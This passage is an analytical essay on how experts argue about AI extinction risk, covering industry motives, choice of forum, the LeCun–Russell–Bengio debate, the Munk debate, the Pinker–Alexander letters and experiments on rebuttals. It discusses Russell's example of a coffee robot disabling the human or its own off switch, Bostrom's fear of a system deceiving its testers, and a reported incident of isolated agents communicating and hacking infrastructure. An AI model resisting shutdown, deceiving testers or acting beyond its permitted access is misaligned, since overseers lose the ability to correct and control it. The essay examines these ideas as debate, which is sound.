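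Kayser-Bril's explanation fits the sequence of events, but so does a simpler one. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and startled researchers and politicians, so both would have talked more about extreme risks in 2023 even if no company had encouraged them. The pause letter is weak evidence of an industry plan, since many of its signatories were academics with nothing to sell. Kayser-Bril has a point about how companies used the attention, because an executive can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer discussing it to discussing deepfakes.

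Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the industry imposed the extinction story. The companies may have amplified the story, but they did not invent it. According to the L.A. Times, arguments about superhuman AI go back to online forums in the 1990s, long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to popularise the fear of such an AI, at first believed it would be friendly.

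The technology newsletter Big Technology gives the most common reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing. The warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations before selling shares. As marketing, the newsletter concludes, they were "a massive failure". Share prices fell during the alarm of mid-September, and OpenAI had already halted some training for two weeks that summer. Big Technology treats the companies' willingness to risk such harm as a sign of sincerity. Trump, who also asked why companies would want rules that could ruin them, took it as a sign of bad faith.

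This reply answers the claim that warnings are advertisements better than it answers the suspicion that large companies want rules to keep out competitors. A rule can cost every company money and still help the biggest, if small rivals cannot afford to comply. To judge that suspicion, an outsider has to read the rules a company proposes and check whom they would bind. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have spared nearly every start-up and fallen mainly on the leading laboratories. A proposal to require an expensive licence for training a model of any size would support the suspicion.

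Fear could also help the companies hire. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the extinction arguments "sci-fi" and says they help the laboratories recruit certain kinds of people. This is plausible, since someone who believes the stakes are enormous may prefer to work where the decisions are made. The recruiting benefit would explain why a company tolerates such talk, but it would not show whether the talk is true.

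In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum considered the opposite danger, that companies would exploit doubt. His paper, *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, also starts with the tobacco industry, along with disputes over global warming and industrial chemicals. Baum thought most scepticism about superintelligence at the time was honest intellectual debate, but that large companies might one day have a strong financial reason to play down the risk and avoid regulation. He predicted that such a campaign would probably succeed, because the subject is inherently uncertain and a company would have plenty of sincere sceptics to promote.

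Leading the Future partly confirms Baum's expectations. Investors with a lot to lose have funded a campaign against restrictions. The Washington Post, in its own words rather than the group's, described the campaign's aim as "to quash a philosophical debate" about AI overpowering humanity, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*. But the campaign has relied less on doubt than Baum expected, since an advertisement like Gober's does not dispute any evidence. He also did not foresee that one of the largest AI companies would fund the other side. His paper does not justify dismissing a sceptic as a company's tool because, by his account, the sceptics a company quotes may well be honest.

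Kayser-Bril and Baum draw opposite lessons from the tobacco companies. Kayser-Bril expects an industry that wants to avoid regulation to exaggerate the danger, while Baum expects it to deny the danger. Each may be right about different companies. But a critic who can explain either behaviour by greed cannot learn anything about the danger from which one a company chose.

### When an interest matters

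A speaker's interest lowers the weight of their testimony when it makes them likely to say the same thing whether or not it is true. The ratio that Goldman applied to experts' beliefs works for their public statements too:

P(the speaker says it, if it is true) ÷ P(the speaker says it, if it is false)

Suppose a laboratory engineer would be 60 per cent likely to warn the public if her company's next model were dangerous, and 10 per cent likely if it were not. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, so a listener who thought the danger 10 per cent likely should raise that estimate to 40 per cent after hearing her warning. Now suppose anyone who speaks out can expect a book contract and television appearances, and the probabilities rise to 80 and 40 per cent. The ratio falls to 2, and the listener should move only to about 18 per cent. If she would issue the warning whether or not the model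 were dangerous, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 10 per cent.

The listener has no reason to go below 10. A motive can make someone's testimony for a claim worthless, but that is not evidence against the claim. People who answer a warning by naming the speaker's employer often miss this, and talk as if they had shown that AI is safe when they have only given the audience a reason to ignore the speaker.

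Statements against a speaker's interest can deserve extra weight for the same reason. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for a safe superintelligence could embarrass an employer that was about to sell shares, so he would be unlikely to make it if a good plan existed. A listener can reasonably trust him less on his estimate of more than 10 per cent, because it also makes his own specialty look important and because no inside knowledge reveals the probability of something that has never happened.

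Interests can also keep people quiet, and silence is harder to notice. Employees who hold shares in a company have reason not to alarm its investors, and those who are not worried have little reason to say so in public. Big Technology observes that whistleblowers can make good careers from podcasts, books and jobs with campaign groups, but says this does not invalidate their warnings. Sceptics' arguments should be treated the same way. A Washington Post editorial said the warnings "merit a certain skepticism" because the people building AI have no special knowledge of machines that do not yet exist. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* pointed out that the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI company in 2025. Readers had good reason to want to know that, but the editorial's point about special knowledge is good whoever owns the newspaper.

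People can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it, so showing that the person has an interest in the conclusion doesn't refute it. When Leading the Future says that fifty different state laws would burden small companies more than large ones, anyone can examine the laws and estimate the cost of complying with them. Anyone can also look for a flaw in a safety researcher's argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, or run an experiment to test it. Knowing who paid is still useful because it suggests where to look for omitted facts, but it can't replace checking the argument.

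Many public statements mix an argument with a request for trust. If a company says that its unreleased model is dangerous and that governments should therefore restrict all such models, outsiders can judge for themselves whether the danger, if real, would justify the restriction. But they have to take the company's word about the model until somebody independent has tested it. More than a hundred people in the field have signed a letter asking for outside evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" of the companies. How much those evaluators' reports can add to a company's word will depend on who employs and pays them.

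## Choosing whether and where to answer

An expert who answers a misleading claim about AI risk can spread it to people who had never heard it, so answering is not always the responsible choice. If the expert does answer, the forum determines how much time they get, who hears them, and whether anyone can check what they say.

### When to leave a claim alone

The most important consideration is how far the claim has already spread. Suppose that a share f of the people who will read the reply have seen the claim before. The reply helps each of them by some amount h. It harms each of the others by a smaller amount d, since some will remember the claim and forget the correction. Answering does more good than harm if

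f × h > (1 − f) × d

If a reply harms a newcomer to the claim a quarter as much as it helps someone who had already seen it, the reply is worth making when more than 20 per cent of its readers have seen the claim. Nobody knows the exact size of either effect, though experiments on rebuttals give a rough idea. A professor with a large following should therefore usually ignore a post that fifty people have read. Ignoring Jacob Coxon's resignation would have achieved nothing, because Ball recounts that by the next day Hinton was on the BBC's Newsnight calling Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

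A claim can also look more widespread than it is. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were boosting many of the September posts on X that attacked people who warn about AI. He conceded that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. If he is right, the number of hostile accounts is a poor measure of how many people agree with them, and an expert who argues with each account only gives it more attention.

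Answering a challenge also takes far more work, relative to making one, than it used to. In *AI #156 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi discusses an employment lawyer whose clients' staff used to send grievances about as long as an email. Some now run to 30 pages, and she suspects AI wrote them. Zvi suggests using AI to shorten such documents. That reduces the reading, but an expert replying to 30 pages of claims about AI still has to check the ones that matter, so no expert can answer every challenge.

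A quick response also risks being misunderstood. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, published a short essay during the alarm over Coxon's posts. He feared that some of its conclusions had been hard to follow in such a charged news cycle, so he wrote a second, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which reduced his case to three points. The first was that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Many readers of the first essay probably never saw the second.

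An expert should also ask who will speak if they stay silent. Sometimes a better-placed person will, as Scott Wiener did when he explained the perjury clause in his own bill. Often the organiser finds somebody else. After the psychologist Steven Pinker refused a public debate in September 2026, the hosts of a podcast discussed him without him there, in a segment of Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* called "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?"

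A two-sided format suits some questions but misrepresents expert opinion on others. Experts agree that AI already causes some harm, so having one speaker for and one against would make that consensus look like an even split. An expert invited to such a debate has good reason to refuse or to ask for a different format. Grace's respondents divided almost evenly on whether the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10 per cent, so equal numbers of speakers come close to representing them, though the format still leaves out people who think too little is known to give a figure. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* complained in September that only two opinions were reaching the public: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are marketing.

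### What each forum rewards

| Forum | Time limits | Checking sources | Audience | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage debate | About 90 minutes, shared by all the speakers | Almost impossible until it is over | People who bought tickets, then viewers online | A quick and confident speaker beats a careful one |
| Social media | No fixed limit, but attention fades within days | Easy to add links, which few people follow | Followers, and strangers who see the angriest parts | Insults crowd out the argument, which splits into side disputes |
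| Exchange of letters | Days or weeks for each reply | Good for both writers and readers | Readers of one magazine or blog | The letters get longer and nobody knows how to stop |
| Legislative hearing | In the US Congress, usually five minutes to open, then short rounds of questions | Good for written testimony, poor for spoken answers | Legislators, their staff and the press | Members choose witnesses who will support a position they already hold |
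| Journal reply | Months | Best, since editors and reviewers can check too | Specialists | The reply appears after the public has moved on |

A written reply works best where readers of the original claim will see it. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued for an international treaty to ban superintelligence in the magazine Persuasion, which then ran an opposing essay, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. Its readers could compare the two and notice a gap in the second. The essay argues that replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" makes a claim about superintelligence much more plausible. But a technology that is more likely to save people than to destroy them could still be quite likely to destroy them.

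Pinker answered a hostile Salon article on a sympathetic blog, which had a different audience. Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, had written in Salon that Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* contained errors that were "perhaps intentionally concealed". The blog, Why Evolution Is True, published Pinker's reply under the headline *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). The blog's readers therefore saw the article called a hit piece before they read the reply, and many of Salon's readers would never have seen the reply.

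Written exchanges sometimes change minds. A blogger who announced that he no longer believed in AI doom received hundreds of responses. He reported in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* that they had changed his mind about one part of his argument and hardened his view of another. Hanania wrote in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that his conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson had shifted his views "quite a bit", though he already knew and admired both men. Both accounts are self-reported, and they show that such changes can happen but not how often.

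A witness at a hearing can speak directly to legislators and file evidence that would take hours to read aloud. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, testified to the US Senate on 30 September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. METR had already published its investigation of that summer's attack on Hugging Face, so senators' staff could compare his answers with it. A witness without such a document depends much more on which questions the members ask.

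Journals allow the most complete replies. In the journal Philosophy of AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied one by one to every critic of their paper on how humanity might survive advanced AI. They answered a defence of alignment (giving AI systems goals that agree with human values) with three challenges from their original paper. Readers can see which objections they answered and how, which no stage debate allows, but hardly anyone outside philosophy will read the reply.

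### Facebook, 2019: would a robot resist being switched off?

On 26 September 2019 Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. It made LeCun's usual case that machines would have no drive to dominate. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and an argument with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio followed in the comments. A reader later copied the exchange to a discussion forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

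Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process, a problem in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, but the robot has a button that would switch off the human. Russell said the robot will always press the button, and that it needs no hatred, ambition or survival instinct to do so.

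Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, assuming that pressing carries no penalty. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million.

LeCun did not dispute the calculation, but compared giving a machine such an objective without safeguards to building a car without brakes. In the toy problem, a safeguard is a penalty, c, for harming a person. Pressing the button then yields 1 − c, so the robot presses it only if c is smaller than p. Zador added that people would retaliate. If retaliation stops the coffee with probability r, pressing the button yields an expected reward of 1 − r, and the robot leaves the human alone if r is larger than p.

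Russell, LeCun and Zador were each right about the problem they had in mind, and LeCun and Zador changed Russell's problem without refuting him. It is harder to say whether designers can think of every penalty they need. The penalty c stops the robot from harming the human, but not from disabling its own off switch. Zador suggested this as a harmless alternative, saying that an all-powerful robot could put a forcefield around the switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes researchers are trying to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, said that there are too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective.

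LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a task that ends, but not of a goal such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which another commenter had given as an example at the start. LeCun further claimed that a second machine built only to stop a rogue one would win "every time" with similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He gave no evidence that this holds when machines fight each other, and Bengio warned that when researchers train one network to judge another, the judging network tends to be biased.

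The best part of the exchange concerned a real system. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought it was unremarkable, because the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them. The example supports both men, since the objective was wrong and people did fix it. Bengio then raised a problem the example leaves open, which is that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and there may be less time to correct them.

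LeCun ended by saying he thought they agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with bad objectives that nobody could change. This was progress because it replaced a quarrel about survival instincts with a question about correcting a machine's objectives. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If so, part of the dispute was about how much risk to accept.

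LeCun also objected that no existing system was autonomous, and that without a design for one, discussing the risks amounted to "arguing about the sex of angels". That objection was reasonable in 2019. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that by July 2026 a swarm of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had found a way to communicate, and had hacked Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. After this incident, LeCun's objection that there was nothing yet to study no longer holds. The incident does not show that people will lose the ability to correct such systems, but its late discovery is evidence against assuming that they will always notice in time.

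Facebook was a poor place for this argument. LeCun complained early on that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair, and Russell answered Zador with sarcasm about whether 2 + 2 equals 4. Bengio's summaries kept the thread readable, but few threads have someone doing that. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) presented the exchange as a debate over whether AI will "rise up and murder us all", which was close to the picture Russell had tried to get away from. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, posted later on a research forum, judged that nobody had significantly changed their mind and that the thread might confuse a newcomer.

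### The Munk Debate, June 2023

LeCun and Bengio met again on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, this time on opposite sides. Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the motion as "be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. All four worked on AI, so the audience heard from informed people.

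The speakers had made up their minds before the debate. A week earlier, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) had quoted LeCun, an AI "godfather", in its headline, calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". A speaker who has said that to the press can hardly concede much on stage. In the online discussion *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a commenter recalled Mitchell arguing that talk of the risk was "ungrounded speculation" because people had exaggerated similar fears before. Past false alarms are a reason to be cautious about a new alarm, but they can't show that it is false.

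Before the speeches, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3 per cent changed their opinions, which implies a final vote of about 64 to 36. Global Nerdy reported a 4 per cent gain for the opponents; rounding may explain the difference. Under the rules, the side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

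When the net change is three points, more than 3 per cent of people may have changed their minds. In a hall of 1,000, support would have fallen from 670 to 640. Thirty people could have switched, or 150 could have left the majority while 120 joined it, for a total of 270. To know how many switched, we would need a record of how each person voted both times.

The rule also favours whichever side starts with fewer votes. Suppose one person in ten on each side switched. The supporters would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, ending at 63.6 per cent, and the opponents would win by almost exactly the reported margin. The result is therefore no evidence that LeCun and Mitchell argued better.

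The vote is also weak evidence of opinion outside the hall. Munk Debates says the event sold out, and people who pay to attend a debate on existential risk are unlikely to be typical. The motion was vague because it did not specify how probable a danger must be before AI "poses" a threat. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could honestly have voted either way.

### Aaronson and Pinker on larger models, 2022

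Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, held a slower debate with Pinker on his blog. It grew out of emails they had exchanged with the AI critic Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson asked whether "GPT-n", a much larger successor, would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. He wrote that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. He left open how capable larger models would become.

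The most specific predictions were about small errors. Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably give the number of trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. According to Alexander's later account, Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 did the sum easily, so Pinker was wrong on this question.

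New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) covered a second round in July. By then the two men were arguing mostly about what intelligence is. Testing new models could show who was right about the trophies, but it cannot settle how to define intelligence, and Pinker was still making the same argument about intelligence four years later.

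The blog preserved what people had said and when, which let Alexander use it against Pinker in 2026. It would now be a less open forum, because Aaronson (2026) says on the site that since July 2024 he has by default treated comments as personal messages to him.

### Pinker and Alexander, September to November 2026

The longest of these exchanges was between Pinker and Alexander, neither of whom is a machine-learning researcher. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist, and The Times' *Steven Pinker* (2025) explains that people seek his views on AI because of his expertise in cognitive science and linguistics. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which a superintelligence may exterminate humanity. Neither has the authority to settle a technical question, so both have to rely on evidence that others can check.

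On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend himself in public. He proposed a formal debate with an audience vote and money at stake. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the magazine Quillette. He said he would "delope", a duellist's word for firing into the ground.

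Pinker called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He said they force a complicated issue into two positions, reward clever put-downs and bring out people's urge to dominate, and that the result depends on who buys a ticket. The Munk vote supports his last point. He also asked why they should bet on persuading an audience rather than on predictions that somebody can verify. He had done one such debate, with Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton, and reported that Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate.

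Alexander answered on his blog and agreed with Pinker that live debates are bad for finding the truth. He wrote that he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on a stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Readers therefore lost nothing from Pinker's refusal that a letter could not supply.

Pinker argued mainly that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, however fast it thinks.

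Alexander replied that nobody needs a theory of intelligence to see that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. Studies of rats, primates and birds have found something similar. He also recalled a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which "proved" that machines can never be bigger than people because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any measure.

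This is a good answer to the claim that we cannot rank minds at all. If systems that are better at translation are usually better at programming too, it makes sense to call them more capable in general. But the 80 per cent describes the scores taken together, so a system could still be unusually weak at a particular task. Alexander accepts that present systems are uneven, and expects continued improvement to lift even their weakest skills above human level. He also expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no reason for that to happen just short of human ability. That is fair, but it is not evidence that the limit is high. We also cannot infer from a high general score how much a machine could find out without running slow experiments, which was the other half of Pinker's argument.

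Alexander had the stronger case on past predictions. He described Pinker as having doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2023 Pinker had noted that models could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". This is a weaker claim than Alexander makes it sound, because a system can improve a great deal without improving exponentially. Alexander also overreached by citing an OpenAI model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics as if it were settled, when the company had announced it only recently.

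Pinker had conceded the main point in his first letter. The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying a report by The Decoder, writes that he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and failing to foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He also noted the irony that many of the people driving that race came from the community that had warned about it. Someone who misjudged both the technology and its makers should be less confident about what either will do next, but these concessions do not show that Alexander's forecast of extinction is right.

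In IT之家's summary, Pinker's second main argument was that stories such as the "paperclip maximiser", a machine that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He also said they assume that a system would insanely pursue a single goal. Russell had answered the first objection in 2019 with his coffee robot, which has no desire for power but disables the human anyway. The second objection is stronger, because Russell's result depends on a robot whose only goal is coffee, and modern systems may have many goals that restrain one another. Researchers can test whether those goals do so when a system is under pressure, and that question would have made a better subject for the letters than whether machines desire power.

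Pinker and Alexander were closer on policy than their fight suggests. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow development. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, finds "more evasion than quarrel", because both men think AI is dangerous and want regulation but no ban. That verdict somewhat understates their difference, since slowing down is urgent if Alexander's estimate is roughly right, but talk of doom distracts from the engineering if Pinker is.

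Much of the exchange was about personal honour. Alexander had accused Pinker on X of making, or helping to spread, the claims that people fear AI because they are male and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, along with "every other dirty attack he can think of". Pinker apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's integrity and denied ever having called him names. He stood by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous", and said that attacking an idea is not attacking a person.

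Pinker himself has criticized a group of people in which Alexander is one of the best-known members. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced a statement in which Pinker wrote that the people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Alexander could have quoted that sentence and asked Pinker to defend or withdraw it. Instead, he announced that he would move on to "directly impugning your honor", which made it easy for readers to dismiss a fair complaint as wounded pride.

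Pinker's second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), appeared on 23 November. Quillette estimated its reading time at 52 minutes, against 8 for the first letter. Its first heading repeats Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?", which had become part of the subject. The reply also juxtaposes two claims in a misleading way. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. He then says that Alexander gives no dates, but that a scenario Alexander co-authored named 2027 as the most likely year, "about six weeks from now". But in the passage of the scenario that Pinker quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030. A reader who misses this will think that Alexander predicted the end of the world within weeks or months. Pinker does add that the authors' median dates were later.

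He made a stronger point when he called such probabilities "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins quotes. Alexander's published figures have varied between about 20 and 33 per cent, and an outsider cannot tell what evidence changed them. But a rough estimate is still more informative than "likely" or "unlikely", and people can check the accuracy of forecasters who also make predictions about nearer events.

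Unlike a stage debate, the letters let both men cite studies and quote each other exactly, but the two had not agreed on a length or when to stop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462*, Alexander asked his readers whether not replying would now amount to conceding, or would be rude. He wrote that if both of them felt obliged to reply, they would have to exchange 10,000-word essays forever. He did not feel that they had made progress, but added that this might be his own bias. They could have avoided the problem by agreeing in September on two letters each, a word limit, and one question that the last letter had to answer.

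## Writing the answer and measuring its effect

Psychologists have tested replies to misleading claims about vaccines, climate change and conspiracy theories on tens of thousands of people. In most of these experiments, the reply defends a settled fact. An expert answering a claim about AI risk can use the same methods, but has to know which parts of the subject have settled facts.

### Correct the facts, name the trick, or stay silent

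In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six online experiments, with 1,773 participants, on how to answer a science denier in a public discussion. Five were about vaccination and one about climate change. In the vaccination experiments, participants heard or read an interview with a "Mr Miller", who opposed vaccination against an invented disease, dysomeria, because doctors could not promise that the vaccine was 100 per cent safe.

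Schmid and Betsch randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first heard no reply to Mr Miller. The second heard a topic rebuttal, which corrects the facts: official laboratories screen every batch of the vaccine, and the disease is far more dangerous. The third heard a technique rebuttal, which names the misleading method: Mr Miller was demanding the impossible, because not even aspirin is perfectly safe. The fourth heard both rebuttals. All participants reported their attitudes and intentions before and after the discussion.

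The table gives the effects in standard deviations so that results from different rating scales can be compared. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who heard the rebuttal scored higher than about 62 per cent of those who did not.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Some reply, compared with none | +0.49 | +0.57 |
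| Topic rebuttal, compared with no topic rebuttal | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with no technique rebuttal | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Both kinds together, compared with one | 0.14, possibly chance | 0.09, possibly chance |

Schmid and Betsch found that either kind of rebuttal helped, with no clear gain from combining them, so an expert with thirty seconds on the radio can prepare one good point instead of two. They also found no sign that rebuttals backfire, even among American conservatives or people with little confidence in vaccines. Those groups seemed to benefit most, although Schmid and Betsch call the subgroup results only suggestive.

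An advocate's replies reduced the damage, but in five of the six experiments the discussion usually still left the audience less favourable to the science than before. Schmid and Betsch therefore advise experts to take part if the discussion will happen anyway, and to refuse if refusing would cancel it. They measured the effects immediately, so they could not tell how long any of them lasted.

Such experiments measure the effect on onlookers. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, which reuses the dysomeria scenario, explains that it deliberately avoided sampling committed deniers because they are much less willing to change their minds. An expert who replies to Donald Trump's "hoax" posts should likewise write for onlookers.

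A hostile tone seems to make little difference to how persuasive a rebuttal is (*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*). An insult probably won't lose the audience, but it won't win them over either, and it can make the opponent unwilling to cooperate later.

Plain explanation seems to work better than analogy. Little and Sulik (2025), in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, collected Twitter replies to the anti-evolution question "why are there still monkeys?" and asked Americans to rate different kinds of reply. Participants found literal explanations clearer and more persuasive than analogies. These ratings don't show whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about comparing AI to pit bulls or cars without brakes, since an opponent can easily dispute whether the comparison fits.

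### Why a consensus message suits climate better than AI

A consensus message tells an audience what share of experts accept a claim. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tried two such messages on 10,527 people. Participants first guessed, on average, that about 85 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. One group then read that the figure is 97 per cent. A second group read this and also read that 88 per cent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. A control group read neither message.

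These are the effects of the 97 per cent message, again in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 |
| Belief that people are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

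Participants readily corrected their idea of what scientists think, but changed their own beliefs only slightly and their support for action hardly at all. More than two thirds of them had a university degree, so the exact figures may not hold for whole populations. Even so, campaigners can't assume that an audience will support a law once it has learned what experts believe.

Adding the 88 per cent figure did not further increase participants' worry, their support for action or their belief that climate change is a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants' guesses about the figure were already fairly accurate, so the message gave them little new information. The figure may also be too low to convince people, since earlier research found that even slight disagreement among scientists weakens such messages.

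About 51 per cent of those who answered Grace's survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. If 88 per cent agreement may be too low to persuade people, 51 per cent is much less likely to. Hearing the figure will raise the estimate of someone who had guessed that 30 per cent of researchers were this worried, but lower the estimate of someone who had guessed 70 per cent. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some participants were told that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree and others that only 63 per cent do. If people's beliefs weaken when they learn that fewer experts agree than they had thought, announcing an even split could reassure an audience that the speaker meant to alarm.

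The message would also mislead, because it needs two percentages, the share of researchers and the probability they gave, whereas a climate message needs only one. Listeners who remember only one percentage may think that 10 per cent of experts expect extinction, or that half do.

One alternative is to describe the range of answers instead of giving a single figure. Another is to cite a narrower claim that experts accept, such as that AI already causes some harm, or a proposal that a clear majority of respondents supported, such as more research on safety. These statements are less dramatic than "experts say 10 per cent" and will probably move fewer people, but unlike that figure, they give listeners an accurate idea of what researchers think.

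### Preventing a false belief

A few weeks after his paper on scepticism as a political tool, which compared AI with tobacco, Seth Baum published *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). It distinguishes between preventing misinformation from spreading and correcting it once people believe it. Baum thinks prevention is often the better choice because the effects of corrections fade. He describes early experiments in which people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been no chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story.

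For prevention, Baum suggests educating prominent people before they make up their minds and making false statements more damaging to those who make them. Some evidence supports the second idea. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to a random group of American state legislators, warning that their reputations would suffer if a fact-checking organisation caught them in a falsehood. Those legislators were then significantly less likely to make false statements. Similar warnings could work for claims about AI that anyone can look up, such as the claim that SB 1047 would send developers to prison for honest mistakes. They would not work for forecasts such as the probability of extinction, which a fact-checker cannot look up.

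Baum also proposed punishing prominent people who are wrong about AI, and suggested spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". His example was Pinker's 2018 statement that, as far as Pinker knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. This was false, since a survey had counted 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's own university. But Baum also treated Pinker's remark that the concept was "barely coherent" as clearly false because the field had its own journal and professional society. These show that people study the concept, but they don't show that it is coherent. A better reply would have corrected the statement about projects and argued about the concept separately.

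Baum uses the word "misinformation" too broadly when he applies it to claims that nobody can yet check. Bostrom fears that a superintelligence could trick its testers into thinking it safe, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects testers to catch a dangerous system before it is clever enough to deceive them. Baum says that for any given system one of the two views must be misinformation, although nobody knows which. By that definition, an honest scientist who turns out to be wrong about an open question was spreading misinformation. An expert answering a claim should reserve the word for statements that evidence already contradicts.

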